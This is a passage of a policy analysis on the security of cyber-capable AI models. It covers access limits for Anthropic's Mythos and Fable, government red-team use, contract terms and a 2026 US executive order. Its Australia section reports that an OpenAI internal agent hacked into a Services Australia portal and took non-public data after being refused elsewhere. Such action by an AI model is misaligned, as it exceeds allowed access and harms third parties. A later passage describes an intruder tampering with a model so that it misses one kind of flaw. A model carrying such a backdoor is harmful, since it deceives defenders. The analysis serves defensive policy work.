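In September 2026, Anthropic offered some customers a temporary exemption from the 30-day rule while it finished the new system. A month earlier, it had called the rule "essential" for detecting attacks spread over many requests. Its filters still check exempt customers' requests as they arrive, but Anthropic can't search their past requests for patterns. Anthropic named only the Fable models in the exemption, so partners looking for flaws with Mythos presumably still have to let it store their requests. OpenAI, by contrast, lets GPT-6 Cyber customers avoid ordinary data storage if they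 set up Private Safety Processing.

### How widely should developers share?

Anthropic argues that restricted access can give defenders only a limited head start. In June it expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the best security tools. OpenAI similarly argues that defenders have a "narrowing window" to prepare, and that giving them access is worth the added risk of misuse.

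The argument for sharing less is that every new user is another possible way in. If *n* organisations have access, each suffers *p* intrusions a year on average, and an intrusion lasts *d* days before someone stops it, the expected amount of unauthorised use per year, in days, is

*n* × *p* × *d*

In the table, *p* is again an invented 2%, and the 14 days come from the Mythos incident.

| Organisations with access | Intrusions a year | Length of each | Unauthorised use a year |
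|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 200 | 4 | 14 days | 56 days |
| 200 | 4 | 3.5 days | 14 days |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | 10 minutes | 14 days |

Glasswing's growth from about 50 partners to 200 would therefore not have increased expected misuse if Anthropic had also learned to stop intruders four times as fast, which seems achievable. With 100,000 organisations, Anthropic would have to stop each intruder within ten minutes, so vetting and monitoring would no longer be enough. The model itself would have to refuse dangerous requests from any user.

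On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable's filters can block requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Forrester reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that Anthropic's tests found no universal way around the filters. This arrangement lets far more people use a capable model, but the filters can also hinder defenders who need to test whether a flaw is exploitable. For instance, the public version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would refuse the same requests from a hospital's security team as from a criminal.

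Narrow sharing also favours companies that are already powerful. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners in Glasswing, compete with smaller security firms that had no access to Mythos. Google, another partner, competes with Anthropic in AI. But many people outside the programme benefit from its repairs. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a hospital that uses Windows gets the update. However, nobody in the programme will have checked the software that the hospital wrote itself.

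The case for early access is strongest for organisations whose code many others use. Each one adds about as much risk as any other partner with similar security, but its repairs protect far more people. Anthropic seems to have followed this reasoning in June, when it chose many companies and non-profits whose code other organisations depend on. A company that only wants to check its own internal systems could often use a security firm with approved access instead.

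The US government can also overrule a developer's decision about who gets access. Anthropic said it had worked with the government before expanding Glasswing in June. It later announced that the government had issued an export control directive suspending all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic again listed Fable 5 as publicly available and Mythos 5 as available to approved partners. Organisations that depend on a restricted model for urgent repairs could lose access without breaking any rules, so they need another tool ready.

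## What should government customers do?

When government agencies use AI to test their most sensitive networks, they should keep the records where the developer can't read them. They should also agree in advance with the developer on how quickly it will warn them after a break-in at the company. US intelligence agencies have already used Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws in classified systems, and a foreign spy would probably value the records of those tests more than a list of flaws in public software.

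### What Mythos found in classified systems

In the first and most alarming public account, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos had broken into "almost all" of the government's classified systems within hours. He said he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA.

Twelve days later, an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a milder version, reported in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had tested the systems together through Project Glasswing. The model had found certain flaws within hours, but the official said this didn't mean it could exploit them in that time. According to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), an official told The Economist's defence editor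 that Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

The exercise was a *red-team* test, in which an organisation authorises people to attack its systems to find weaknesses. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) stresses that nobody broke in from outside and that the Associated Press relied on a single anonymous source. Warner could still be partly right, because the official didn't deny that the testers got in.

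The public doesn't know which networks the agencies tested, how many flaws the model found, how serious they were, or whether anyone has fixed them. It also doesn't know what the testers gave the model to start with. If they gave it a login and a map of the network, finding flaws within hours is weak evidence of how well an outsider would do, who would first have to reach a network that may have no internet connection. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

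### Why the records are worth stealing

To test an agency's network, a model has to learn, from someone or on its own, which machines are on the network and what software they run. The log records those details, along with which attacks worked and which failed. A thief who reads the log learns how to break into the network.

Some of these weaknesses will also last longer than flaws in public software, which customers can fix once the vendor releases a patch. If an agency has connected its machines in an unsafe way, no vendor will issue a patch, and the agency may have to redesign part of the network.

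An invented example shows how much a stolen log could help an intruder. Suppose breaking into a network takes five steps. Each step has ten equally plausible methods, only one of which works, and every attempt has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm. An intruder who has to guess would get through all five steps unnoticed about 26% of the time. With the log, the intruder would need only five attempts and would succeed about 77% of the time.

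A foreign state could obtain an agency's AI test records without breaking into the agency or the developer. If the agency sends the records over an ordinary encrypted connection, the state could store the traffic and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer, when parts of the agency's network may be unchanged. When agencies move to quantum-resistant encryption, as the NSA urged in December, the connections carrying these records should be among the first they upgrade.

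### Anthropic's engineers at the NSA

The NSA may also be using Mythos to attack other countries' networks. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help it use the model for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers help with live operations or only set up and adapt the model.

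TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* reports that the NSA first used Mythos on its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then began exploring offensive uses. The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities* also gives the figure of six engineers but takes it from another outlet, so it may not be independent confirmation.

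If the reports are right, the records of this offensive work would interest different thieves than the records of defensive tests do. A log from a defensive test helps someone attack the United States, while a log from an offensive operation would help the target find the intruders and fix the flaw they used. The offensive log could also reveal flaws in common products that the agency has decided not to report. An agency that does both kinds of work should therefore keep the two sets of logs apart, with different staff and different keys.

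The engineers would be attractive targets for recruitment because they would know something about both Anthropic's systems and the NSA's plans. Six people are easier to vet and watch than a whole company, but when they return to their old jobs, the agency can't make them forget what they learned.

### Three places to run a model

An agency can use a model on the developer's cloud servers, on a *government cloud* (data centres that a cloud company sets aside for public bodies), or on an isolated network that the agency controls. The table shows how each arrangement would usually work, as inferred from its design. A contract can change some of these details.

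| | Developer's cloud | Government cloud | Isolated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the logs | The agency, and the developer unless the system prevents it | The agency, and perhaps the cloud company's administrators | The agency, and any developer staff it lets in |
| Who holds the weights | The developer | The developer and the cloud company | The developer and the agency |
| How updates arrive | The developer installs them on its servers | The developer sends them to the cloud company, which installs them | Someone carries them in on a drive after checks |
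| What an intruder at the developer would reach | The agency's requests, any stored logs, and the weights | The weights and the next update, but usually not the logs | The weights and the next update |

Moving the model to the agency's isolated network protects the agency's secrets but puts the developer's weights at greater risk. Suppose that in a given year the developer has a 10% chance of a serious break-in and the agency has a 5% chance, and that the agency keeps its own copy of the test results either way. If the model runs in the developer's cloud, the chance of theft is 10% for the weights and about 14.5% for the test results. If it runs on the agency's network, the chances are about 14.5% for the weights and 5% for the test results. The agency and the developer therefore have reason to disagree about where the model should run.

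Confidential computing might reduce the conflict by letting an agency run a model without being able to copy it. But makers of current AI chips don't claim that the chips can withstand physical attacks, and an agency with the chips in its own building would have plenty of opportunity to attack them.

Isolation also stops the developer from watching for misuse. If an agency employee used the model to build exploits for sale, only the agency could notice. Updates would arrive late too, so the agency could miss flaws that a newer model would find.

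Even an isolated agency has to trust the updates it receives. An intruder at the developer could alter a model so that it overlooks a particular kind of flaw. Comparing hashes would show whether someone changed the file on its way to the agency, but not whether an intruder changed it before the developer computed the hash. The agency can test each new version on programs with known flaws before relying on it. This would reveal a general loss of skill but could easily miss a failure to detect one kind of flaw.

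Agencies can use different arrangements for different systems. An agency that uses a commercial firewall could test a fresh copy of it in the developer's cloud without revealing where its own firewalls are or how they are set up. It could use a government cloud for sensitive but unclassified systems. For classified networks, the isolated option is worth its drawbacks because the logs would be so damaging if an adversary obtained them.

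### What the contract should cover

An agency's contract with an AI developer should give the agency ownership of everything the model finds about its networks. It should bar the developer from using the agency's requests for training or showing them to people who rate the model's answers, since about 50,000 people used Anthropic's feedback platforms in less than a year. The agency can't easily verify that the developer has deleted the requests and findings, but if the developer stores them only in encrypted form and the agency holds the keys, the agency can make every stored copy unreadable by destroying the keys. It would still have to trust the developer not to have kept an unencrypted copy.

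Flaws in commercial products need a different rule, because other people use those products too. If an agency owned every finding, it could stop the developer from telling Microsoft about a flaw in Windows. The contract could instead let the developer report such flaws under its normal deadlines, without saying where the agency found them. An intelligence agency that wants to use a flaw would probably resist this.

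Only named staff with security clearance should be able to open the agency's logs, and only on the agency's computers. The agency has to sponsor their clearances, which takes time, so it should start before an emergency. Clearance alone isn't enough, as Peter Williams's thefts from Trenchant showed, so two people should have to approve any copying.

The developer also shouldn't pass an agency's findings to a subcontractor without permission. Anthropic sends flaws in open-source software to six outside firms for checking, and the people who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April worked for Anthropic's vendors. A contract can require the developer to list every supplier that could read the logs and to hold each one to the same terms. The list may be incomplete, because a developer doesn't always know what its suppliers depend on, as the chain from LiteLLM to Mercor showed.

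An agency with audit rights could check what RAND's assessors reportedly couldn't see from outside Anthropic. The industry may be becoming more open to this. Daily Sabah reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wants developers to give independent evaluators access to their internal systems. An agency could also run an inexpensive test by putting the address of a fake server in its logs. Nobody would have a legitimate reason to contact that server, so a connection would suggest that someone had read the logs. But a cautious thief might never try the address, so the absence of a connection would be only weak evidence that nobody had read them.

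The contract must also say how the agency will keep working if it loses the model. US agencies faced this problem in June 2026 because of an order from their own government. On 12 June the administration told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied, and parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5.

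Defense One gives two accounts of the access the NSA still had. One person said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under existing arrangements, while the official who spoke to The Economist's editor said its red teams had lost access to Mythos. Private security teams were affected too, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes widespread frustration at the sudden loss.

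More than 100 security experts asked the administration to reverse the directive. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many of the experts regularly used other models for the same work. If they are right, an agency that had already approved a second supplier could have continued much of its testing.

A second supplier is even more important if someone breaks into the first. An agency that suspects tampering could return to an older copy of the model, but only one made before the break-in. The intruders at F5 were inside for at least a year before the company noticed them. If a break-in at an AI developer went unnoticed for that long, the latest copy the agency could trust might be too outdated to find the flaws that matter.

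Disputes with a developer, like break-ins, can interrupt an agency's access to a model. The US government put Anthropic on a national security blacklist for refusing to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). An agency should agree with the developer on permitted uses before relying on its model for urgent work.

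### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

A break-in at an Australian agency shows why a contract should say when a developer must give notice and to whom. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal AI agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. After failing to get restricted data from one health body, the agent hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the national health insurance system.

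The agent had found a way to make the server run commands without a password. It read parts of internal program files, created a small test file and retrieved non-public statistics. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent read patients' records or took passwords.

| Stage | Dates in Australia | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
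| From that record to OpenAI's email | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| From the email to confirmation of the flaw | 10 to 15 September | 5 |
| From confirmation until the prime minister's office and other central bodies knew | 15 to 19 September | 4 |

If a contract had required notice within three days of discovery, the email would have arrived at least 26 days earlier. That requirement would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently hadn't noticed the break-in. The company found it only while reviewing billions of test and training runs. A useful contract would therefore also set a deadline for the developer to check its logs.

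The email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where the public reports security problems. Services Australia has a security centre that operates around the clock, but nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. A telephone number for the centre in OpenAI's files could have saved most of this time, as could a clear statement at the top of the email that someone had already used the flaw.

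Government contracts could require AI developers to report a possible breach in two stages, with a short first warning and the details to follow. OpenAI now promises to notify those affected immediately and send regular updates. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Some early warnings will be false alarms, but an agency can only watch its systems for an intruder if it knows there may be one.

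Contract terms would protect only customers, but the agent could have broken into an organisation that had no dealings with OpenAI. A law could cover everyone, and Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. Australia's government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. IAPS, a US think tank on AI policy, has proposed a common standard for reporting the risks of models that developers use internally, as OpenAI was doing here.

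### Official guidance and the executive order

In late June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that advanced AI could sharply change cyber threats within months. CBS News reported that in December the NSA advised operators to isolate and monitor systems they can't fix immediately. That advice is more practical than the Five Eyes warning, and it also suits a classified network with flaws that will take years to repair.

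*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, places duties on agencies but hardly any on developers.

| Subject | What agencies must do | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of government systems | Give it priority within 30 days, with binding directives from CISA for civilian agencies | Nothing |
| A clearinghouse for software flaws | Set it up within 30 days | Nothing, though they may take part |
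| Deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" | Create a classified testing process within 60 days, with the NSA's director making the decision | Nothing, though they may submit models |
| Early access for the government | Design a voluntary framework within 60 days | Nothing, though they may give access for up to 30 days |
| Permission to release a model | Nothing | Nothing, since the order authorises no licensing |

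Even the agencies' duties depend on available funding, and outsiders can't sue to enforce them. According to The Next Web, the White House drafted a 90-day early-access period but shortened it for fear of losing ground to China. Press accounts say the order's 30-day period comes before public release, but the order's text places it before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, so the government would get it first.

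That early access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. The order sets no security rules for the developers' own systems, doesn't require them to report break-ins, and doesn't tell agencies which terms to put in their contracts. An agency that wants security rules or break-in reports has to negotiate for them itself.

The clearinghouse, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini lists among the order's main provisions, is supposed to help Treasury, the NSA and CISA coordinate searches for flaws, check the results and get patches to users. Volunteers who maintain software might then receive one report of a flaw instead of several. But the clearinghouse could also become the country's largest collection of unfixed flaws, and the order gives no rules for protecting it. The agencies could limit the damage from a theft by leaving exploits with whoever found the flaw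 and keeping only what they need to spot duplicates and contact the maker.

CISA also has to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations can rarely afford a security team, so an account at a small hospital may be much easier to steal than one at a large bank. Instead of giving them accounts, CISA could pay an approved security company to test their systems.

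The government can still compel developers by other means. It issued the directive that shut down Mythos 5 only ten days after Trump signed the order.

### Should the state help protect developers?

Developers have good reason to ask the government for help, because they face foreign intelligence services that no company can match alone. Brianna Rosen wants the government to share threat assessments and expertise, which would help developers prepare. The government also sometimes detects a theft that the victim has missed, as the FBI reportedly did at Trenchant.

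*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) went further, proposing that the government place auditors inside AI companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and make sure that model weights were protected before developers built sufficiently capable systems. It argued that the government would be much less able to respond once someone had stolen a powerful model. It also recommended regular drills, which would have been useful practice for notices like the one Services Australia received.

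An AI company might reasonably ask why it should take security advice from the NSA and the CIA when both have lost control of their own hacking tools.

The objection is strongest when getting help involves giving an agency a copy of something. In the earlier example, the developer has a 10% chance of losing its weights in a year and the agency has a 5% chance of losing anything it holds. If government advice cuts the developer's risk to 6% but the agency receives a copy of the weights in return, the chance that someone steals them is about 10.7%, slightly worse than with no help. If the agency gives the same advice without taking a copy, the chance is 6%.

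Agencies can warn a developer about an attacker, test its defences or sponsor clearances for its staff without holding its weights or flaw reports. This help still creates some sensitive material, such as a list of the weaknesses that government testers found, but much less than holding a copy of the model would. The order's early-access scheme doesn't specify whether the government would receive a copy of the weights or use the model on the developer's servers. The weights would be safer if they stayed on the developer's servers, though classified testing might be hard to run there.

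Agencies could also help, without having to hold any secrets, by paying more for models whose developers meet a higher security level, with outside testers checking the claim. This would give developers a reason to spend on security even without a law requiring it, as long as the contracts were worth more than the cost of compliance.

Developers' flaw reports would be safer with CISA, whose job is to defend networks, than with the NSA. The NSA knows the most about foreign hackers, but it also has uses for unfixed flaws, and the order gives it a role in both the clearinghouse and the choice of covered models. The NSA could still warn developers without seeing their reports.
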